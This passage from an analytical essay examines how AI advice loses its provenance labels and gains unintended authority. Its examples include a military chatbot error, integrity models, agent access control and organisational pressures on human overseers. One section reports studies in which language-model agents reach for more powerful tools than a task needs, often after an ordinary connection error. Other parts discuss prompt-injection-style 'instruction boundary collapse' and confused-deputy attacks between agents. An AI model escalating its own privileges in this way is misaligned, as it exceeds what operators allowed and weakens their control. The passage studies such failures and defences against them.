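This explanation and automation bias predict different effects from the label "suggested by AI". If people defer to machines, the label should make them more likely to follow the advice. If the loss of labels is the problem, people should follow advice less while it is labelled and more once the label is gone. Berger and colleagues' data give the second prediction some indirect support, because people who knew that an AI disagreed with them adopted its wrong answers only 20% of the time. A proper test would send the same wrong recommendation through one,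 two and three handovers, with and without its label, and measure how many people act on it.

### The Chinese ship

In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 18 September), Lillis and Cohen (2026) described an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report was about a Chinese ship in the Middle East that was supposedly carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

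According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the Israeli outlet's summary of a CNN story, an analyst at Special Operations Command wrote an intelligence report about the ship with a chatbot's help. The analyst entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, drawing on information from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence from government databases and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and circulated the result.

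The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces a long passage from CNN, which attributes the details more carefully than some summaries do. Four sources described plans for an interception. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and another source said military aircraft were in the air. Just before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had used AI to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the material on board. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

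Accounts differ on who caught the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a Special Operations Command analyst. In CNN's article, officials caught it, and the analyst had written the report. CNN's version is more reliable because the Post's article is a summary of it.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to its questions. All the published accounts trace back to the same four anonymous sources. It is unclear whether the chatbot expressed any doubt about the cargo, so the incident is better evidence that a claim can lose its source than that it can lose its caveats. It is also unclear whether learning about the AI prompted officials to check the cargo, or whether they discovered its involvement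 because they were already checking. A label would probably have helped in the first case, but might have made no difference in the second.

The format of the flawed analysis probably mattered. Schuler (2026) observes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar layout apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers treat a standard layout as an unwritten provenance label because they assume that a document in that form has been through the usual steps. That assumption was safer when an analyst needed an afternoon to write up a guess. Software can now format one in seconds, so the layout is much weaker evidence that anyone checked the contents.

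Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's answer, but not the officers who prepared to board the ship, because they didn't know a chatbot was involved. Deference may explain how the error got into the report, while the missing label helps explain why aircraft took off in response. The subject must have contributed too, since a wartime report of nuclear components on a ship would have moved quickly whoever wrote it.

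People also left out doubts and sources long before chatbots existed. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to brief colleagues on the uncertainty in their data, or even to ask where the data came from. With AI, she said, it is easier to be confident and there is "so much less visibility into where the data is coming from". The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* raises a similar concern that even if only humans can order a nuclear launch, AI elsewhere in the system may create "false confidence" in the information they use.

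Warnings can be lost in the same way. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation into a missile strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an Iranian school in late February 2026. Investigators found two central failures: a missed note from an intelligence analyst and systems that did not communicate. The military was using AI to select targets at the time, but these failures could have happened without it.

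### Less trusted data and more trusted data

Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem since the 1970s. In 1977 Kenneth Biba proposed a model for protecting the integrity of data, meaning its freedom from improper change. Every program and every piece of data has a trust level, and less trusted data must not alter more trusted data. In the strict version, a program at level *p* may

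read data at level *d* only if *d* ≥ *p*, and

write data at level *d* only if *p* ≥ *d*.

Suppose the chlorine setpoint and the program that writes it are at level 3, while the model and its recommendations are at level 1. The write rule keeps the model from changing the setpoint directly, but if the level-3 program could read the recommendation, it could copy 2.4 into the setpoint. A level-1 number would then have changed level-3 data without any program breaking the write rule. The read rule prevents this by keeping the level-3 program from reading the recommendation.

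That is too strict for most advisory systems, because software could never bring the advice and the controls together. Biba also described a less strict version, the low-water-mark rule. A program may read anything, but its level falls to that of the least trusted data it has read. Once the setpoint program reads the recommendation, it drops to level 1. It can still prepare a message for the operator, but it can no longer write the setpoint. This comes close to what designers mean by "advisory". However, the program can't make legitimate changes either until something restores its level.

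### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described a related fault in 1988. A compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file for its debugging output. One user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did and used it on the user's behalf. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

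A waterworks could accidentally build a system in which advice loses its label. Suppose a scheduling program has write access to the controls so that it can apply supervisor-approved changes from a shared list. An advisory AI model has no access to the controls, but it can add notes to the list. It adds "Chlorine dose 2.4", and the scheduler, which treats every line as approved, changes the setpoint. The plant's records would show that the scheduler made the change, which it had permission to do.

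Hardy's remedy was to make each request carry its own permission. The scheduler would then act on each line with the rights of whoever wrote it, so a request from the model to change the dose would fail because the model has no right to change it. But this remedy alone does not help if the supervisor tells the scheduler to apply tonight's plan and the plan contains a number from the model, because the supervisor has the right to make that request. Only a label on the number itself would reveal the problem. Trust labels alone are not enough either, because a laboratory technician's chlorine result may be the most reliable figure in the plant even though the technician has no right to change the dose. A plant therefore has to track both where a number came from and whose permission the program is using.

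### How AI agents rank instructions

Language models make this tracking harder because they receive instructions and data as one stream of text. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the failure to keep commands separate from data "instruction boundary collapse".

Model providers try to prevent this by ranking instructions by source and training their models to follow the higher-ranked ones when instructions conflict. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's published chain of command, which covers root, system, developer and user instructions. Text that a tool returns, such as the contents of a file, has no authority to give instructions by default. Anthropic's Claude has a related hierarchy that is explicitly not strict. However, He and colleagues found that agent software can re-present text at a higher rank when it delegates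 a task, so the ranking depends on an accurate record of where the text came from.

Even a perfect ranking of instructions would solve only part of the problem, because it governs commands, and most advice acts as evidence. If a tool returns "Turbidity is 40", a model can give that sentence no authority as an instruction and still raise the dose because of it. Similarly, the chatbot's error about the Chinese ship was a false statement about cargo, which no ranking of instructions would have stopped.

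### Agents that choose more power than they need

A confused deputy can only misuse powers it has, so an agent that avoids powerful tools limits the damage. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents do this on 544 simulated tasks in areas such as databases, healthcare and infrastructure. Each task came with three limited tools and three more powerful ones, and any one of the six could complete it. The limited tools sometimes failed temporarily, for example because of a connection error. Agents had up to five turns, and Yang and colleagues counted the cases in which an agent used a more powerful tool before trying all three limited ones.

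Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of cases. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small open model Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10%. All eleven are older than the leading models of late 2026, which may well have lower rates.

The better models mostly turned to a more powerful tool after a limited one had failed. GPT-5.2 went straight to a more powerful tool in only five cases, but it switched to one in 13 cases after trying one limited tool and in 35 after trying two. About nine in ten of its lapses therefore came after an error unrelated to permissions. At a waterworks, an agent that could not post a note to the operator's panel because the network had dropped might try again through a maintenance account that can also write setpoints. This could happen without anyone attacking the system or telling the agent to take control.

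General safety training did not reliably reduce needless use of powerful tools. A method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests cut one small model's score on a test of harmful behavior from 67.4% to 10.5%, and another's from 41.9% to 6.7%. But needless use of powerful tools fell only slightly in the first model, from 68.8% to 62.5%, and rose in the second, from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense, since the tasks were harmless and the models had nothing to refuse. Written instructions to prefer limited tools did reduce such use, but they worked less well once those tools began to fail.

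Training aimed at the problem itself worked better. It cut the rate at which Qwen3-8B reached for needless power from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. That rate is still too high for a plant, so something outside the model has to limit what the agent can do.

### Access control for agents

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, an outside limit of this kind. SEAgent labels every tool by what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive the action is, how private its results are and whether they can be trusted. It also gives agents and databases trust labels, modelled partly on Biba's. While the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph showing how information has passed between tools, agents and databases. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph against a set of rules.

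One rule blocks any write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity if information from an untrusted outside source has reached it by any path. Suppose an agent at the waterworks reads a supplier's web page and sends a summary to a second agent, which then tries to change the dose. The graph still connects the change to the web page, although the second agent never opened it, so the software blocks the change. The label survives the handover because it is tied to the path the information took rather than to the summary's wording.

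None of the attacks tested against SEAgent succeeded, including those that used one agent as another's confused deputy. SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an agent with no protection. IsolateGPT, an earlier system, completed up to 34% fewer tasks and raised false alarms in up to 20% of tasks that needed several tools. In tests with several agents, SEAgent reached up to 10.7% more goals than the baseline, used over 38% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) and took about as long.

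The results are encouraging, but a plant should not adopt the framework's assumptions without thought. SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches, whereas a plant would want to block such an action by default if it can change a setpoint. Somebody also has to assign the labels, and Ji and colleagues had a language model propose them and people check them. Most importantly, they assume that an agent exceeds its role only when hostile input prompts it to. Yang and colleagues found that agents also do so after an ordinary connection error, which the rule about untrusted sources would not catch because no such source is involved.

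### Labels that survive copying

The same idea can protect advice that passes through both people and programs. Each message carries a trust level and a limit on its authority. When software copies, combines or summarizes messages, it calculates both values for the result.

trust of the result = the lowest trust level among the inputs and the software that processed them

ceiling of the result = the lowest ceiling among the inputs

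A minimum can't be higher than any of the values it is taken from, so repeated copies, translations or summaries can't raise either value. Suppose the night-shift summary combines a laboratory result at trust level 3, a turbidity reading at level 2 and the model's dose at level 1. The summary is at level 1, and a summary of that summary can't be higher. If the model's dose has a ceiling of "may prompt a check", every program's restatement of it has the same ceiling.

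Ordinary software has to do this calculation, because a model should not write its own labels. In the trials described in *Narrow and Deep*, the building-control agent reported setpoint changes that had not happened. The receiving program should also look up the ceiling in a protected register, because an intermediary could have altered the value that arrives with the message.

The rule would have given the chatbot's answer about the Chinese ship a low trust level, and the second use of AI could not have raised it. An officer opening the finished report would have read something like "Cargo identified by chatbot from manifest data; no analyst has confirmed it". A ceiling on the report would have done less, because the commanders already had the authority to intercept a ship and the ceiling would not have taken it away. It could still have required a second source before anyone planned an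 operation around the report. According to Schuler, the Pentagon's own principles already require military AI to be traceable, but CNN found that different parts of the military use different tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

The label has to describe each claim separately. A label such as "Cargo identification: chatbot" lets readers see what to check. Officials are trying to bring AI into nearly every part of military work, so a stamp reading "AI-assisted" would soon appear on reports in which software had only corrected the spelling. Readers would learn to ignore it, much as Skitka's students gained nothing from the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

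Labels are least reliable where a person retypes or repeats the advice. At the eight American plants with one-way data links, the label is lost when an operator types the dose into the controls. The entry screen could include a field for the number's source, but a hurried operator may pick whichever answer is quickest. The label is even more easily lost in a phone call. These gaps are a reason to keep chains short and to let the last person open the original message.

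Keeping the label in the plant's records also lets developers exclude the model's own past recommendations, or give them less weight, when they retrain it.

### When almost everything becomes untrusted

The main objection to these rules is that low trust spreads. Suppose 5% of a plant's sources are untrusted, each summary combines five items, and later summaries combine five earlier ones. If the sources are all different and independent, most summaries will include untrusted material after a few rounds.

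| Rounds of summarizing | Sources behind the result | Chance that all are trusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 77% |
| 2 | 25 | 28% |
| 3 | 125 | 0.2% |

After three rounds, 998 summaries in 1,000 carry the lowest label, so staff can no longer use it to tell a sound summary from a bad one. They would then ask for a way to switch off the rules, and a manager with work to finish would probably agree.

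Ji and colleagues warn that overly broad rules raise many false alarms. If their software remembered every connection indefinitely, a web search in one task could make it block an unrelated request for a photo later. They therefore clear the graph and the agents' working context after each round. If a later task needs something from an earlier one, the software retrieves that item and restores its connections.

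A plant can limit the spread in similar ways. If the summary keeps a label for each line, the model's chlorine estimate does not lower the trust level of the pump readings next to it. Staff can also check the untrusted items before they go into the summary. On average, only 1.25 of 25 sources would be untrusted, so checking one or two items could often clear the whole summary. If nobody has time to check an item, the software can leave it out.

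### A recorded human act

The usual reply is that a person may raise a trust level, provided the system records who did it and why. The operator at the waterworks could take a hand sample, confirm that the river is murky, and raise the turbidity reading's trust level from 2 to 3. The new level would then be based on evidence that did not come from the model.

The ceiling on the model's recommendation should stay where it is. If a supervisor decides on a dose of 2.4, the supervisor issues a new order under their own name and attaches the recommendation as evidence. The recommendation remains advice, and anyone who later asks why the dose changed can see who decided it. If people could raise the ceiling instead, it would soon lose its purpose, because someone could raise it at every handover.

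A human act alone is not enough, however. A person circulated the report on the Chinese ship, which gave the chatbot's answer the standing of an official finding. The officers had no record of what the analyst had checked. A useful record would state who approved which claim, on what evidence, and when the approval lapses. Naming the person may help, since Mosier reports that pilots who felt more accountable checked the automation more often.

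An approval needs to expire for the same reason that a manually raised priority does. When one of SEAgent's rules calls for a person's decision, the user can block the action (the default), allow it once, or always allow that pattern. The last option is convenient, but it creates a permanent rule that takes precedence in later decisions. After a year of such choices, a plant with strict rules could have exceptions for nearly everything its agents do.

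The number of approvals also has to stay small. An operator who must raise 200 trust levels in a night will approve them without looking, and the record will still list each one as approved by that operator. Planting errors in a simulator would show how often that happens.

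## The view that organisations turn advice into orders

An operator can know that a recommendation came from a model, doubt it, and still accept it because refusing would cause more trouble. On this view, an organisation's targets, forms and way of assigning blame give advice its unintended authority. In the imaginary waterworks, the night operator accepts a dose of 2.4 milligrams per litre to avoid explaining to a manager why it is still 2.0.

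This explanation doesn't require the operator to make any error of judgement. A plant could therefore distinguish it from automation bias by removing every penalty for refusing advice and changing nothing else. Operators who trust the machine too much should go on accepting its wrong advice, while those who were avoiding trouble should start to refuse it.

### What a refusal costs

A speed target can limit how often staff disagree with software, even if it sets no explicit limit. Suppose a caseworker has 480 minutes to close 40 cases. Agreeing with the software takes 10 minutes a case, and disagreeing takes 25 because the caseworker has to gather evidence. The caseworker can disagree five times and still finish on time (35 × 10 + 5 × 25 = 475 minutes), but not six. If the software is wrong in eight of the 40 cases, a caseworker who disagrees in all eight will miss the target.

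Australia's Robodebt scheme put staff under similar pressure from 2016 to 2019. It compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and sent debt notices when the two differed. Employees were supposed to review the notices, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), many processed them without proper review because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The employees had the power to override the system, at least in theory, and understood it well enough to do so.

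Forms can also make refusing a recommendation more work than accepting it. Many managers ask for a written reason only when an operator disagrees with the software. Their motive is sensible, since refusals may reveal faults in the model. But an operator with a weak suspicion and a lot of other work then has to choose between accepting with one tap and writing a paragraph to refuse.

Blame may matter more than either. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation turns out to be right. They would have to defend the override as their own decision, whereas they could point to the software if they had followed bad advice.

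A simple calculation shows how these costs combine. Let *p* be the operator's estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong. Let *A* be the blame for accepting a wrong recommendation, *R* the blame for refusing a right one, and *t* the extra effort of refusing. Accepting has an expected cost of *pA*, and refusing costs *t* + (1 − *p*)*R*. An operator who cared only about these costs would refuse when

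*p* > (*t* + *R*) / (*A* + *R*).

With invented values of *A* = 4, *R* = 10 and *t* = 2, the operator refuses only if the chance of error is above 86%. If accepting a wrong dose does nine times as much harm as refusing a right one, the plant is better off with a refusal whenever the chance of error is above 10%. If the form is more trouble than any blame for accepting (*t* greater than *A*), the operator's threshold rises above 100%, so the operator accepts even advice that is certainly wrong. Real operators also care about the people who drink the water, so the calculation exaggerates how readily they accept bad advice.

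Some staff can't reject a system's advice, even if they are willing to face the consequences. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers could formally change the result. The EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and that the system's output was hard to check against the individual case. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities, so the pressure to comply started above the advisers.

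Employees may also do what they think their employer wants even when there is no explicit penalty for doing otherwise. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals followed unfair recommendations from an AI system as readily as fair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness even when those interests were only implied.

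### Kentucky's judges

The best long-run evidence comes from American courts. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a defendant's risk score when setting bail. It made release without a money payment the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, and judges who departed from the default had to give a reason. Disagreeing therefore took slightly more work than agreeing, as it does under many employers' rules.

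Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, and by more among those the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

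This pattern fits poorly with automation bias, which should strengthen as people get used to a tool. It fits better with judges comparing the consequences of each choice. A judge who requires bail against the tool's advice has to write a few words, while one who follows the advice and releases someone who then commits a serious crime may anger voters. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac made this argument in a report on Kentucky and Virginia. According to the American Constitution Society's *ACS Releases Roadblock to Reform* (2018), they concluded that the tools had not meaningfully reduced incarceration, because judges were responding to political incentives to look tough on crime.

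Politics may not be the only reason. Stevenson also found that missed court dates and pretrial crime increased along with releases, so some judges may have decided that the default was too lenient. The figures show that a requirement to give reasons has little influence against a stronger pressure, but they don't separate political motives from concerns about leniency, or show whether judges rejected the tool's bad recommendations more often than its good ones.

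### A US insurer's forecasts

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, is defending a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The tool's forecasts may have had more authority than the company says. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, owns the tool. The plaintiffs are patients with Medicare Advantage plans, or the families of such patients who have died. Under these plans, private insurers provide the US government's health coverage for older people. The plaintiffs allege that the company used the tool to deny care instead of having doctors decide.

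UnitedHealth's health-services arm, Optum, rejects this. It described the tool as a guide that helps inform providers and families about the care a patient may need, in a statement quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. It also said coverage decisions follow government criteria and the terms of the plan.

The most important allegation for the organisational explanation is that managers set a goal for clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. The health news outlet STAT reported that internal documents showed this goal, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a forecast of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, it left almost no room for judgement. If it applied to an average over many patients, an employee could approve a longer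 stay for one patient but would have to offset it with a shorter stay for another. Optum's description could be accurate in either case, because a forecast can be a guide under the company's rules and still determine the length of a stay if the company judges employees by how closely they follow it.

No court has decided whether this happened. In 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract, because its plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The company then asked to begin with the narrow question of whether it had used nH Predict in place of its medical directors for the named plaintiffs, but the court refused. That question would have been a poor test of the organisational explanation, under which a doctor may sign every decision and still have little freedom to depart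 from the forecast.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires the company to hand over evidence that bears more directly on this. The evidence covers performance evaluations, pay and discipline since November 2017 for care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-hospital care. The company says it began using the tool in July 2019, so the records should allow a comparison of incentives before and after. The company doesn't have to disclose the tool's source code or data, but that matters little for this explanation, since a target could give even a very accurate forecast too much authority.

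The order also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that the insurer's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing fits the plaintiffs' case, but other policies may have changed in the same period. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, responded to posts reviving the claim that the tool has a 90% error rate. The complaint bases that figure on denials reversed on appeal. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the figure can't be applied to all the tool's forecasts.

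In May 2026, the court gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for the case to proceed as a class action, and required the parties to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). On 1 September, it gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and told the parties to propose extensions to other deadlines (*Scheduling Order*, 2026), so a trial may come later.

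### Patriot and Aegis

Organisations can also train people to defer without penalising anyone who refuses. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, compares the US Army's Patriot missile-defence system with the Navy's Aegis. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar, and both have one mode in which a person must decide to fire and another in which the system fires unless a person stops it. Because the systems offer such similar choices, differences in how they are used should come largely from the two services.

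Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because crews have very little time to decide whether to engage a ballistic missile. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, in training that critics later described as "rote drills". During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units misclassified coalition aircraft in two incidents, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed an attack on a target that the system had misidentified. The operator formally made the decision, but the Army's training had made refusal unlikely.

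The Navy put more weight on human judgement. Several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warns them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may be faulty. This approach also failed in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but that the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military aircraft.

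The comparison is weaker than it looks. The Navy manual dates from three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it can't show how that crew had been trained, and it may partly reflect lessons from the disaster. The two systems also have different missions, and a handful of incidents in different wars can't establish which policy is safer. In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, faulted Patriot's displays and software as well as the Army's procedures.

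Kahn and colleagues fairly describe the Patriot crews' behaviour as automation bias. The Army's default and its drills produced the crews' trust in the system, so the organisation and the psychology were parts of the same cause. Protecting crews who refused would have done little good, because few had been taught to doubt the system. The Army would have had to change the training and the default.

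### Credit scores and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that the restriction probably doesn't cover most uses of AI, because a person has some part in them. An organisation could therefore try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software suggests.

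In December 2023, the EU's top court ruled in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a contract. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores.

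The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have nobody to question, because SCHUFA could say its work was only preparatory and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

This comes close to a legal test of effective authority, because it depends on how the lender uses the score, not on what the contract calls it. The court set no percentage for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement between scores and decisions would not be proof on its own. The ruling concerns decisions about people, so it applies to a chlorine dose only by analogy. It also doesn't make the advice any easier to refuse. Where the law permits an automated decision, the applicant can usually demand that a person review it, but the reviewer may work for the lender and have the same targets as its other staff.

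### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses the reviewer more directly. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it in any particular case, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article treats as a particular concern for systems that give recommendations. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

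An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The first group includes safety components in the water supply, so a model that advises on chlorine could count as high-risk. But the Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A supplier that calls its model advisory has a reason to claim this exemption, and evidence of what operators do with wrong advice would help settle whether the claim is true.

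Article 14's requirement that overseers be aware of automation bias is modest, since a briefing on the bias only partly protected Skitka's students. The article also enables overseers to refuse the AI's advice, but it doesn't address the consequences they will face for refusing. Article 26 requires that overseers have authority and support, which could cover those consequences if regulators interpret the requirement as applying to targets and blame.

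The EDPS paper, which is technical advice and not a legal interpretation, lists assumptions that rules of this kind can rest on, such as that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it, that operators have the authority to decide, and that oversight can make up for a system's defects. For workplaces where operators rely heavily on recommendations, it proposes a presumption of automation, under which the organisation should treat the system as if it were acting alone. Managers at the waterworks would then have to ask whether the plant would be safe if every recommended dose went straight to the pump. That standard is demanding for a system that only advises, but reasonable if operators accept nearly every recommendation.

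### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed tools?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. The policies then give officials an excuse to adopt a faulty tool, since a person will supposedly catch its mistakes. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green adds that the policies let an agency "shirk accountability" when the tool causes harm. The agency can blame the employee for not overriding the tool, and the supplier can say the tool only gave advice.

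The reply is that Green's evidence describes bad oversight, and that people with enough time, information and authority do catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gives this some support. It examined a period when a technical fault had made some of the county's risk scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though an override could require a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with other information about each family. Similarly, the radiologists in the Singapore trial, who often removed the AI's suggested findings, could check those findings against the X-ray.

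Neither case shows that reviewers catch most errors, and the wider evidence is mixed. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved results where people were better than the AI, but worsened them where the AI was better. If that holds generally, human review will become less useful as the tools improve, even if organisations fund it well.

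In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) take a position between the two. They argue that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it, and that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for harm they had no power to prevent. They add that researchers do not yet know under what conditions oversight works. Green's remedy is therefore sensible. He would require an agency to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before adopting the tool. Allegheny County might have been able to produce such evidence, but the Polish job centres almost certainly could not have.

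### Equal effort to accept or refuse

Each term in the earlier formula can be changed. Using the same invented numbers, the table adds one control at a time.

| Arrangement | Blame for accepting wrong advice (*A*) | Blame for refusing right advice (*R*) | Extra effort of refusing (*t*) | Operator refuses if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons required only for refusals | 4 | 10 | 2 | 86% |
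| Same effort either way | 4 | 10 | 0 | 71% |
| Also protection for overrides | 4 | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| Also audits of accepted advice | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10% |

Equal effort is the easiest control to introduce, but with these numbers it achieves little until the plant also deals with blame. If a manager shortens the form and refusals don't change, that doesn't show the operators are biased.

The waterworks could ask for a one-line reason whichever button the operator taps. If each reason takes a minute to write, eight recommendations a day would take only eight minutes. At 200 a shift, it would take more than three hours, and operators would paste in the same sentence every time. The waterworks could instead ask for reasons on a random tenth of those recommendations, which would take about 20 minutes. The software should select them before the operator responds, so that refusing never triggers the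 request.

Speed targets need the same treatment. In the caseworker example, allowing 15 extra minutes for each refusal would remove the hidden limit of five a day. Some staff might then refuse sound recommendations to gain time, so a supervisor would also have to check a few refusals. Dropping the target may be simpler for work in which a wrong decision does serious harm.

Organisations should drop any target for agreement with the software. The reported 1% goal at UnitedHealth is an extreme example, but a waterworks that praises the shift with the highest acceptance rate creates the same incentive on a smaller scale.

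### Protection for overrides

The EDPS argues that operators can use their power to override only if they do not fear consequences from the organisation, stated or implied. A written rule helps. Such a rule could protect operators from discipline if they refuse a recommendation on reasonable grounds and it proves right, and could require managers to judge the refusal by what the operator could have known at the time. Operators must also be able to refuse without a manager's permission, or the pressure will shift to the manager, as it did in Poland.

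The protection should not cover careless refusals. People turn down much good advice, as Berger and colleagues found, and a plant that defended every override would lose much of the model's benefit. An operator has a good reason to keep the dose at 2.0 if the turbidity sensor is overdue for calibration, but not to refuse every change after midnight.

Some pressures are outside the organisation's control. A court administrator, for example, could not have promised a Kentucky judge that voters would forgive a release that ended in a murder. When outsiders will blame one kind of error far more than the other, an internal rule can reduce the imbalance but not remove it.

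### Audits of agreements

Most organisations review the cases in which staff disagreed with the software, because these are few and look like exceptions. Errors that staff accepted then stay hidden. At Plant A in the earlier example, operators accepted 950 recommendations, 40 of them wrong, and refused 50. A manager who studied all 50 refusals would find none of the 40 errors. A random sample of 100 acceptances would contain about four on average, with about a 99% chance of at least one.

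A high rate of agreement should prompt such an audit. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, Spain's system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. To find out whether the officers were still judging for themselves, an auditor could give a sample of files to experienced officers who see neither the system's rating nor the original decision, and compare their assessments with both. The auditor should take particular care with cases the system rated low, since wrongly accepting a low rating may leave a victim without protection.

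Audits of this kind come after the event, so they can't prevent the first harm. They also work only if someone can later tell which decisions were wrong. The waterworks can check its decisions against laboratory results, but an insurer may never learn whether a patient who went home early would have recovered better with another week of care. Planted test cases avoid this problem because the organisation already knows the right answer.

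If managers discipline every operator who accepted a wrong dose, operators will start to refuse sound advice to protect themselves. An isolated mistake may call for a conversation with one operator, but if the whole night shift accepts the same kind of error, managers should first look at the shift's targets, staffing and forms.

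## The view that authority should be granted openly

Some engineers would rather make good advice binding than keep asking people to review it. They think the harm comes from unclear authority. If nobody has decided in advance whether a machine's recommendation outranks a supervisor's order, operators have to decide during an emergency, and they may not all decide the same way. At the imaginary waterworks, managers who held this view would either let the model set the chlorine dose within stated limits or state that its recommendations were only suggestions.

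The best evidence for this position comes from aviation, where one machine's advice had less authority in practice than intended.

### The collision over Überlingen

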